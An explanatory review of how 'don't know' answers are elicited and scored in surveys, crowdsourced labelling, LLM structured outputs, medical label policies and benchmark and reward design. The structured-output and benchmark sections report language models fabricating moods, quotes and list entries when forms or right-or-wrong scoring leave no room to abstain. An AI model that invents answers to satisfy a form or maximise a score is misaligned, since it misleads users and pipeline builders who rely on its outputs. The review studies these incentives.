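Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's test on three online platforms: the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an academic survey of Americans; Google Surveys, a commercial service; and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. About 2,600 people took a five-question quiz. A random half were encouraged to guess, and the rest were encouraged to say "don't know". The table shows how encouraging guesses changed the average number of answers per person, using estimates from the *Supplement for Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*.

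| Platform | Fall in "don't know" | Change in correct answers | Change expected from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election study | 0.14 | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| Google Surveys | 0.12 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Mechanical Turk | 0.33 | +0.30 | +0.11 |

On Mechanical Turk, nearly all the abandoned "don't knows" became correct answers. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in correct answers is 0.13 to 0.47, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. The central estimate implies that about 86% of the abandoned "don't knows" came from people who knew the answer, while the bottom of the interval implies less than 10%.

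Brown and Pope found no sign of hidden knowledge on the other two platforms, but their test was weak because few people changed their behaviour. If every abandoned "don't know" on Google Surveys had hidden a correct answer, the gain would have been just 0.12. Based on the supplement's standard errors, the true change could be from roughly −0.16 to 0.22, so the result is compatible with a lot of hidden knowledge or none. The contrast between platforms is better supported, although with survey weights the gap between Mechanical Turk and the election study is statistically significant only after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics.

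Brown and Pope attribute the contrast to the workers' experience. People who post tasks on Mechanical Turk often include attention checks, questions that catch careless readers, and can reject work they consider poor. Rejections lower a worker's approval rate, and many tasks are open only to workers with a high rate. Someone who has learned that mistakes can lead to rejection may choose "don't know" even when fairly sure of the answer, although this quiz had no penalty for mistakes.

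This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because Brown and Pope randomised the quiz's wording, not the workers' history. Workers encouraged to guess may, for example, have been more willing to look up the answers. Differences in knowledge between the platforms are a less likely explanation, because the workers scored about the same as everyone else when the wording encouraged "don't know".

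The result matters for AI because developers have used the same marketplace to label training data, including images, text and recorded speech. The approval filters are also common in labelling work. For one set of labelling experiments, Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou accepted only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks and had at least 95% of their past work approved, so a worker with exactly 100 tasks could have had at most five rejections. If such a worker skips an image, the image may be unclear, or the worker may have a good idea of the answer but not want to risk another rejection.

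Dropping the filters can let in unusable responses. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed workers about labelling language data, and set a lower approval requirement than usual to hear from people whom the filters exclude. The researchers had to discard 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete.

### Paying for "don't know"

If past consequences shape what people say, paying them should change it, partly because money can encourage them to think harder. Boudreau and Lupia describe an experiment in which two groups took a quiz of fourteen political questions, with a minute for each, and one group earned a dollar per correct answer. Payment raised the number of correct answers by 11%, and by 32% among people who followed politics only some of the time. Participants had no time to look anything up, so some of what looked like ignorance was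 probably satisficing, which means answering without much effort.

Paying survey respondents can also separate ignorance from party loyalty. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether inflation rose under a particular president, and the answers tend to favor their own party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) tested how many people believe these answers and how many give them out of loyalty. They ran two experiments in which some people earned money for correct answers. The gap between the parties shrank by about 55% in one and 60% in the other. In the second experiment, another group earned money both for correct answers and for saying "don't know", and the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment.

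Their model explains why the extra payment matters. Consider a question with two answers, one of which flatters the respondent's party. Let p be the probability that the respondent gives to the flattering answer, c the pleasure of cheering and I the payment for being right. People also value honesty, so in the model the flattering answer is worth (1 + I)p + c and the other is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). The respondent gives the flattering answer when

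c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

Someone who thinks the flattering answer has only a 20% chance of being right, and whose c is 0.8, cheers when there is no payment, because the right-hand side is 0.6. A payment of I = 1 doubles it to 1.2, and the person answers honestly. But for someone with no idea, p is one half and the right-hand side is zero however large the payment for correct answers, so this person loses nothing by cheering. A reward for "don't know" can change this person's answer, because cheering then means giving up certain money.

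On this reading, about 60% of the gap in the second experiment came from people who knew better, and another 20% from people who were aware that they didn't know. The second inference is less secure, because paying for "don't know" also attracts people who sincerely hold a belief but aren't sure of it. The size of the payment affects how unsure they have to be to choose it. If a right answer paid a dollar and "don't know" paid 60 cents, anyone less than 60% sure would earn more on average by saying "don't know", whether or not they cared about either party.

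Shen and colleagues reduced the partisan gap without paying for answers. On nine questions about subjects such as Barack Obama's birthplace, Mechanical Turk workers were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. The gap was 21 points for workers who had a "don't know" option, were asked not to guess and didn't see a line about what "some people believe". Removing that line alone didn't reduce the gap. The option and the request also lowered the share of correct answers, but only on questions where the truth suited the worker's party. Greater caution alone should have lowered it on the other questions too, so the lost answers look more like partisan guesses that happened to be right. A correction that assumes random guessing wouldn't account for these properly.

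### Double or nothing

People who label data usually earn a fixed amount for each item they complete, so they lose money by leaving an item blank but may not by guessing carelessly. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes it worthwhile for workers to skip questions they are unsure about. The buyer bases the payment on a few questions with known answers, mixed in with the rest so that workers can't tell which they are.

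Their example has three such check questions. The payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, so three correct answers earn 80 cents. A skip leaves the payment unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. Suppose a worker has answered two check questions correctly, has 40 cents so far, and is 30% sure of the third. Skipping keeps the 40 cents, while answering gives a 30% chance of 80 cents, worth 24 cents on average, so the worker should skip. If the worker is 70% sure, answering is worth 56 cents on average and is the better choice.

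The break-even point is 50%, the same as when a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains. A buyer who wants a different threshold T can multiply the payment by 1/T for each right answer instead of doubling it. Answering with confidence p then multiplies the worker's expected payment by p/T, so it raises the expected payment only if p is greater than T. This holds no matter how many other questions the worker has answered, as long as none of those answers is wrong.

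A buyer could get the same 50% threshold with a rule that sounds less harsh than losing everything over one mistake, by adding up a full share for each right answer and half a share for each skip. But under that rule, someone who tosses a coin on every two-option question and someone who skips everything both earn 40 of the 80 cents on average. Under the doubling rule, both earn 10 cents on average. Shah and Zhou proved that the doubling rule is the only one that sets the right incentive for skipping and also pays the minimum to a worker who gets every attempted check question wrong.

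Shah and Zhou tested the new payment rule on Mechanical Turk in nine labelling tasks, with 35 workers per task for each payment rule. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who couldn't and who earned a fixed amount per correct answer. Skipping also leaves fewer labels, so they combined the labels from several workers by majority vote on the five multiple-choice tasks. Errors were still lower in most cases, often by half or more, for similar or lower total pay. But workers got the new rule and the "I'm not sure" button together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The theory also assumes that workers maximise their average earnings. A worker who hates losing 40 cents may skip at 60% confidence, and the buyer would again lose answers that were probably right.

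The skips show which questions are hard. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021), which analyzed 161 questions from 11 surveys, found that the share of people saying "don't know" explains about half the variation between questions in how confident the other respondents are. A buyer who deletes the skips therefore loses a good clue about which labels to trust.

Shah and Zhou worry that Mechanical Turk workers guess too much, while Brown and Pope found them holding back answers they knew. Both can be right, because ordinary labelling jobs pay nothing for a blank, whereas Brown and Pope's quiz had no penalty for "don't know" and the workers had learned elsewhere to fear mistakes. What "don't know" means depends on how the person has been penalised for wrong answers and for not answering, so the same worker may guess in one task and withhold a known answer in another.

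## Forms and label sets with no entry for missing evidence

Developers who use a model as a teacher often want its answers in a fixed format that a program can read. They send the model a form, usually in a text format called JSON, with a schema that lists the fields and the values each may take. If a required field for a customer's mood accepts only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", a teacher with no evidence about the mood still has to choose one of them, much like someone answering a poll that doesn't offer "don't know".

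Required fields are common partly because the software needs them. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to the company's feature for filling in such forms, tells developers to mark every field as required, though they can let a field take the value null, meaning empty. It warns that a model will try to follow the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it, and may hallucinate as a result. Some instructions prescribe a made-up answer. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models extract information from images, includes a prompt that tells the model to enter the first category on the list if it can't find a required category and the schema has no default. On the form above, every customer whose mood is unknown would be recorded as "positive".

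### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave thirteen models the same unanswerable question in three formats. The models saw social media posts with counts of likes and replies (12,400 and 870 in one example) but no text from any reply, and had to describe how people were reacting. Any specific claim about the reactions was therefore a fabrication. The three formats were prose, a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or null in every field, and a form that accepted neither. The last form required a mood from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction.

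| Model | Fabrication in prose | In a form with an escape value | In a form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. It nearly always reported the lack of evidence when the format allowed it to, and never did otherwise. But the evidence supported no mood on the closed list, so any correctly completed form counted as a fabrication. The last column therefore mostly measures whether a model will depart from the form. Haiku did so in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly.

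Many pipelines would discard that explanation because a program expecting a form can't read it, so the data would lose an honest abstention. The remaining data would still contain fabrications. Opus broke the form in 39 of 53 trials, and about 7 of the other 14 outputs were fabrications.

The middle column is better evidence of whether escape values work. All nine open models fabricated in 60% to 100% of trials with an escape value available, and Usman concludes that escape values help only the most advanced models. But the open models also fabricated in 91% of prose trials on average, so the form without an escape value raised the rate by only 9 points. Most of these models would have invented an answer in any format. An escape value is more useful for a teacher like GPT-5.5, which already detects that the evidence is missing.

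Telling models not to infer the mood didn't reliably prevent fabrication. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. When models had to fill in the form, it made no difference to four of the six models Usman tested, though each model had only ten trials. It did stop Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter open model, from fabricating at all.

### Enforced grammar and closed lists

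Developers can make a model follow the form by enforcing a grammar. Before the model produces each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would violate the schema to zero and rescales the rest. Usman tried this with five open models. They fabricated answers in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. In 40 trials each, none of the five used the escape value for the mood, the themes or the representative reaction. Two used it a total of 12 times for how controversial the post was, after inventing everything else.

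Usman takes this as a sign that the models avoid the escape value when using it would mean giving up an answer. A simpler explanation is that they failed to detect that the question was unanswerable, since the same five models had fabricated answers in 82% to 100% of prose trials. Usman didn't run GPT-5.5 with an enforced grammar, so it is unclear whether a model that abstains in prose would also abstain with one.

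The type of field also affects how often models invent answers. In a second task, the models filled in forms about customer support calls that had no transcript. GPT-5.5 invented a mood from the closed list in all 20 trials, often choosing "frustrated" on the basis of details such as earlier contacts. It never invented a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. The list of complaints, which had a minimum length, contained invented entries in 3 of 20 trials. A closed list with no option for missing evidence is therefore riskier than a text field, where a model can write that the information is missing. But the pipeline has to recognise such entries, or it will store "no quote available" as the customer's words.

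When Usman supplied the missing transcripts as a control, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models each filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials, so the Claude models weren't refusing forms in general. The control doesn't show whether a model would overuse an escape value when it has the evidence, because these forms had none.

PhantomFill is the work of one researcher, with about 40 trials in each cell of the main experiment. That is enough to rule out chance as the reason for GPT-5.5's difference between formats, since the 95% confidence intervals for its fabrication rate are 0–13% in prose and 91–100% in the required form. The study gives less certainty about how far its results apply elsewhere. Usman built the inputs from templates and removed all the relevant evidence, while real documents often contain some. Sonnet's results differed even between Usman's two tasks. It fabricated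 crowd reactions in 90% of trials with the required form but never fabricated a customer's words. A language model judged the prose answers, while a program scored the forms, so part of the difference between formats could come from the scoring. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Tests with real documents and tools

Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, ran a related test on 558 real documents, including emails and medical case reports. They asked eight open models to list items such as the requests in an email, sometimes with a minimum number of entries. When a document had fewer items than the minimum, models often padded the list. In one example, the schema required at least three requests but the email contained only one, so the model added an explanatory sentence and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

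With no minimum, 34.5% of lists were too long. Stating a minimum of three or five entries in the schema raised this to 55.4%. Enforcing the minimum through the grammar raised it to 90.1%, as expected, since the grammar almost rules out shorter lists. Allowing "N/A" as an entry lowered the figure to 51.0%. Closed models may pad lists less, since GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only 3 of Usman's 20 trials.

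The documents with nothing to list are the closest match to Usman's posts. When the grammar enforced a minimum of one entry, models made an entry in 82.4% of cases. With "N/A" available, this fell to 30.0%, slightly below the rate with no minimum. So open models can use an escape value, though PhantomFill might suggest otherwise. The better result may be because Barali and Paudel's prompt explicitly told the models to use "N/A" when information wasn't available, and because several of their models were larger than any open model Usman tested. Their two smallest models, which PhantomFill also tested, hardly used "N/A".

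A common safeguard, checking that every entry appears in the document, misses about half of the padding because much of it is real text of the wrong kind. Many pipelines also automatically return a form that fails validation to the model with the error message, but this made padding worse. Among the short lists that Barali and Paudel sent back to Qwen3.5-9B, the share with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. Telling the models in the prompt that fewer entries were acceptable removed the padding effect on average, but they then missed 24.3% of the real items, compared with 17.0% when there was no minimum.

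Restricting a model to a closed list of answers can make it abstain less, even when the list includes an option such as "None". In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models requests with ten possible tools, such as a weather service, and told them to answer "None" if no tool fitted. Lee compared unrestricted answers with one-line answers that could only be a tool's name or "None". For the smallest model in English, the restriction cut correct abstention from 65.0% to 35.5%, while correct tool choice rose by 17 percentage points. The one-line limit accounted for 6 points of the loss and the closed list for the other 23.5.

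Lee tested the three models in English and Korean. Abstention fell clearly in four of the six model-language combinations and didn't clearly rise in any, while tool choice improved in all six. A developer who checks only questions with an answer would see only improvement. Abstention fell less in the largest model, by 8.8 points in English and with no clear change in Korean, so the result may not apply to the much larger models usually used as teachers.

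A form can also follow the schema perfectly and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. Some of these errors are misreadings of evidence that is there, not forced answers.

### Training on uncertain labels

None of these experiments trained a student on the completed forms. An older project, *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), did train models on a program's labels, and compared several ways of using the label "uncertain". It used 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. The program searched the radiologists' reports for 14 types of observation, mostly diseases, and labelled each one positive, negative or uncertain. For example, "no evidence of" fluid in the lungs counted as negative, and "may represent" fluid counted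 as uncertain. If a report didn't mention an observation, the program left it blank. But the three labels add up to 100% of the published training data, so the blanks seem to have become negatives.

Irvin and colleagues then trained image models under five policies for the "uncertain" label. The first treated it as positive and the second as negative. The third, "ignore", left that observation out of the training loss for that X-ray. The fourth made "uncertain" a separate class, and the fifth replaced it with the probability estimated by a model trained under the "ignore" policy. The table gives the AUCs for the five observations they evaluated. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

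| Observation | Labels uncertain | As positive | As negative | Ignored | Own class | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 15.7% | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 3.5% | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.828 | 0.854 | 0.831 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 12.8% | 0.899 | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 6.2% | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
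| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 5.0% | 0.934 | 0.931 | 0.928 | 0.936 | 0.932 |

No policy was best for every observation. Making "uncertain" its own class gave the highest average, but the five averages differed by less than 0.007. The validation set had only 200 patients, and the gap between the best and worst policy was statistically significant for just two observations, atelectasis and cardiomegaly.

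The policies probably did well on different observations because "uncertain" meant different things. Radiologists who wrote "possible atelectasis" often meant that it was the likeliest explanation, so treating the label as positive worked well. For the heart, many uncertain labels came from borderline cases or from phrases such as "stable cardiac contours", which could describe a normal heart or an enlarged one. Reports also often contained the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which made both labels uncertain. When radiologists reviewed such X-rays, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation wasn't. This explains why treating "uncertain" as positive had the lowest score for consolidation. (The paper's text names treating it as negative as the best policy there, but its table has three others slightly ahead.)

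If q is the share of uncertain cases in which the condition is present, treating them all as positive mislabels a share 1 − q, and treating them all as negative mislabels a share q. Treating them as positive is therefore better when q is above one half, and treating them as negative is better when it is below. The damage also depends on how many uncertain labels there are. Consolidation had 12,730 positive labels and 23,976 uncertain ones. If q were 0.2, treating the uncertain ones as positive would add about 19,200 false positives, and just over half of all the positive labels would be wrong.

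Later work softened the labels. Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, replaced each uncertain label with a random number between 0.55 and 0.85 (the positive version) or between 0 and 0.3 (the negative version). Because the usual training loss is linear in the label, this is equivalent on average to labeling the condition 70% or 15% likely. Softening raised the average AUC from 0.860 to 0.874 for the positive version and from 0.858 to 0.871 for the negative one, but the positive version still did worse on consolidation. A single probability can't match a q that varies between observations. Pham and colleagues chose the ranges by trial and acknowledge having no clear justification for them. Researchers still use the original policies, for example in *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on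 Low-resolution images* (2025).

The CheXpert results show that keeping uncertain labels, dropping them or converting them to positive or negative can change a student's accuracy. They don't show whether the student can abstain, because the evaluation used only positive and negative reference labels. Even for the model trained with a separate "uncertain" class, the evaluation left that class out and divided the probability between positive and negative.

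Tsymbalov (2025) came closer to testing this in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, using a classifier that sorts customer requests into about 250 categories and can answer "unknown". Deleting training examples lowered its accuracy more than relabelling them with the most similar wrong category, so a forced answer that is nearly right may do less harm than dropping the item. But when Tsymbalov made the share of "unknown" labels high enough, the classifier answered "unknown" to every request.

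### Checking a form before using it

A pipeline builder can start by adding an escape value to every closed list and telling the teacher when to use it. It's also worth checking that the software accepts the value. One example in OpenAI's guide defines a temperature unit as text or null, but its list of allowed values contains only F and C. Under the general JSON Schema standard, null would be invalid because it isn't on the list.

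The next step is to run the teacher on questions it can answer and on matching questions with the evidence removed, as Usman did with the transcripts. On the unanswerable questions, the builder should count how often the teacher uses the escape value, invents something or breaks the form. On the answerable ones, it is important to count how often the teacher still uses the escape value.

The scoring has to separate an explicit null from a missing field, because otherwise a builder can't tell an abstention from an output that stopped too early. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a document extraction benchmark, counts a value as a hallucination if the reference has null, and a missing field as an omission if the reference has a value. An unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) treats a missing field as null.

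Both error rates matter because most questions in a pipeline are usually answerable. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 questions have no answer, and the teacher uses the escape value on 90% of those and on 5% of the other 9,000. It produces 900 correct abstentions, 100 fabrications, and 450 abstentions on answerable questions. If the pipeline keeps all 1,350 abstentions as training targets, a third of them teach the student to abstain when it should answer.

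The test also needs enough questions. After 40 trials without a fabrication, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, while 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. If the teacher does fabricate, asking for prose answers to the same questions will show whether the form is the cause. GPT-5.5 needed only an escape value, but a teacher that also invents answers in prose needs a different prompt or has to be replaced.

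During actual data collection, the builder won't know which questions are unanswerable. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a check in which a model processes each document twice. It fills in every field on one pass and lists only the values it finds in the document on the other. A value that appears only on the completed form is more likely to be invented, so the pipeline gives it lower confidence.

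## Scoring rules that give a guess more than "I don't know"

An escape value on a form only helps if choosing it doesn't count against the model. Many tests and training rewards give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that this is a large part of why models still hallucinate. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026.

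Their explanation has two parts. Pretraining, the first stage of training, makes some false statements hard to avoid. Later stages could remove many of them, but the scores developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow consistent patterns, so models rarely get them wrong. But a model can't work out a birthday that the text never mentions, because there is no pattern to infer it from. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

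They prove that making only true statements is, in a sense, harder than telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Then

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ,

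where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays V/E is small, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A well-calibrated model that can't sort true birthdays from false ones will therefore also produce false ones.

Calibration here concerns the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text, not the confidence it states. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability they have in the training text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large because the training text doesn't answer every question that way. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

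For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. The bound builds on an estimate by Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, the model will not have seen about 20% of the birthdays that come up next.

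Kalai and colleagues conclude that such a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, but this figure omits the smaller terms in their formula. With 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the full formula gives a lower bound on the error rate of about 18% for 100 million training examples and less than 8% for 1 million.

The bound also depends on strong assumptions. It requires each question to have one right answer, which is random, unrelated to other questions' answers, and can be written in only one way. These conditions fit birthdays better than birthplaces, which a model can partly guess from a name. The bound also requires new questions to come from the same distribution as the training questions, and the training text to contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors than the bound implies when text contains mistakes or when people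 can phrase a fact in several ways. They cite later experiments that largely support the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

A model can still hallucinate after training on clean text with plenty of abstentions. The proof treats "I don't know" as a valid response and allows any number of abstentions in the text, and the bound still applies. Abstentions don't count towards the singleton rate, so a text with more of them can have a smaller bound, but any facts that appear only once still raise it. This is because a model imitating the text will produce dates about as often as the text does, including for people it has learned nothing about. To avoid this, later training has to make the model abstain where the text would have given a date, so a model that doesn't hallucinate should be badly calibrated in this sense.

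### Ten benchmarks

Developers train models further to reduce these errors, and many of their techniques work to some extent. They then compare versions of a model using benchmarks, most of which mark each answer right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this marking, guessing is a better strategy than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined how ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards score "I don't know". Only WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' messages out of 10, gave it any credit. WildBench's grading instructions award 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" would probably score below a partly invented answer. SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs,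 scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a wrong fix. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, also reports calibration error, but a model can get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Some benchmarks reward abstention, but they get less attention. HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, includes a social bias test where "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but its main leaderboard omits that test. Even a benchmark that records abstentions can reward guesses. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, counts unattempted questions separately. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum, but companies often use accuracy alone as the headline result.

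OpenAI's 2025 blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, shows what that hides by comparing two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is 2 points more accurate, but it makes almost three times as many errors. If each wrong answer subtracts c from the score, o4-mini scores 24 − 75c and the newer model scores 22 − 26c. They tie at c ≈ 0.04, so o4-mini is the better model only if a user would accept about 25 more wrong answers for one more right answer.

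For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA themselves. Their figures differ somewhat from those in the blog post but show the same pattern. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. They then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

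Political scientists use the same test to find out whether quiz-takers' "don't know" answers hide knowledge. GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining on 61.7% of the questions and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, so only about 9% of those abstentions became right answers. Its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Most of its abstentions therefore seem to have reflected ignorance, and the accuracy score penalised the model for reporting it.

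### Stating the penalty in the question

Test designers have long subtracted marks for wrong answers, but the right penalty depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. If a benchmark applies a penalty without stating it, the model has to guess how much errors matter. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question. For example, the question might state that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure.

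The rule can also offer partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. The two have the same effect if the credit equals the confidence threshold that the penalty sets, as with a credit of 0.75 and a penalty of 3. Adding one of these statements to an existing benchmark would test whether a model can adjust how often it abstains to suit the stakes. With a penalty of zero, developers could still measure how much the model knows when told to guess.

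Kalai and colleagues tried this with four models on SimpleQA, combined with a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The table shows the effect on the ordinary benchmark, which doesn't mention scoring. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published scores with and without a 1-point penalty.

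| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check | Penalty at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |

Abstaining lowers accuracy, by up to 13 points for Grok 4, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject the check for all four models. But the check removes about two to four wrong answers for every right answer lost, so it's worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good.

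When the question stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested. With a penalty of 1, the gains ranged from 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for GPT-5. With no penalty, they were 1 or 2 points. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods.

When errors carried no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. That makes the no-penalty result less impressive than it sounds. Developers already know that ordinary benchmarks don't penalise errors, so they could do the same on those benchmarks without an open rubric. The experiment does show that a method for reducing hallucinations needn't lower accuracy if the system can switch it off, but developers would still have to want low error rates the rest of the time.

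Stating a 1-point penalty also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score under that penalty from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. The check with no stated penalty did better than the stated penalty alone for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and about equally well for the other two. The models nearly always abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. Stating the penalty doesn't help much if a model is too sure of its wrong answers. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

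### From a benchmark to a reward

Kalai and colleagues tested finished models and didn't train any, but they argue that benchmark scores also influence training because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. In synthetic supervision the connection is often more direct, since developers can use the same right-or-wrong score to select which of a teacher's answers enter the data or to reward the student.

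Suppose a teacher model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. The pipeline samples eight answers, grades them and keeps one that is right. If the attempts are independent, at least one will be right about 94% of the time. The student model is then trained on a correct answer, with no sign that the teacher usually gets the question wrong. The pipeline would never keep an "I don't know" from among the eight, because it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

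In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong reward discourages abstaining, but a penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. Suppose a student makes 16 attempts at a question, of which 3 are right, 7 are wrong and 6 are abstentions. If each wrong answer loses a point instead of scoring 0, the average reward falls from about 0.19 to −0.25. Abstentions still score 0, which is now above the average, so training makes them more likely. The 3 right answers also become more likely, but on balance training shifts the student from answering this question to abstaining.

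*TruthRL* (2025) trains models for truthfulness using a three-way reward of this kind, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It reports that models trained this way hallucinated less on knowledge questions than models trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The reward fixes the threshold for answering at 50% confidence, so a student that learns the rule perfectly will abstain at 45%, even when the user would have liked its best guess.

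Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In their method, called RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

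p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it without reducing accuracy.

The logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest confidence, would sometimes favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest one here. At 30% confidence, an honest answer would score about 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while an answer the model knew to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty for uncertainty is never larger than the expected gain from answering.

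### One question at 30% confidence

The rules give different incentives for the same question. The table shows the average reward under each rule for a model with a 30% chance of being right. The RLCR figures assume the grader treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%.

| Rule | Answering | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.30 | 0 |
| Three-way reward, as in *TruthRL* | −0.40 | 0 |
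| Penalty of 3 for a wrong answer | −1.80 | 0 |
| RLCR, stating 30% confidence | 0.09 | 0 |
| RLCR, stating 100% confidence | −0.40 | 0 |

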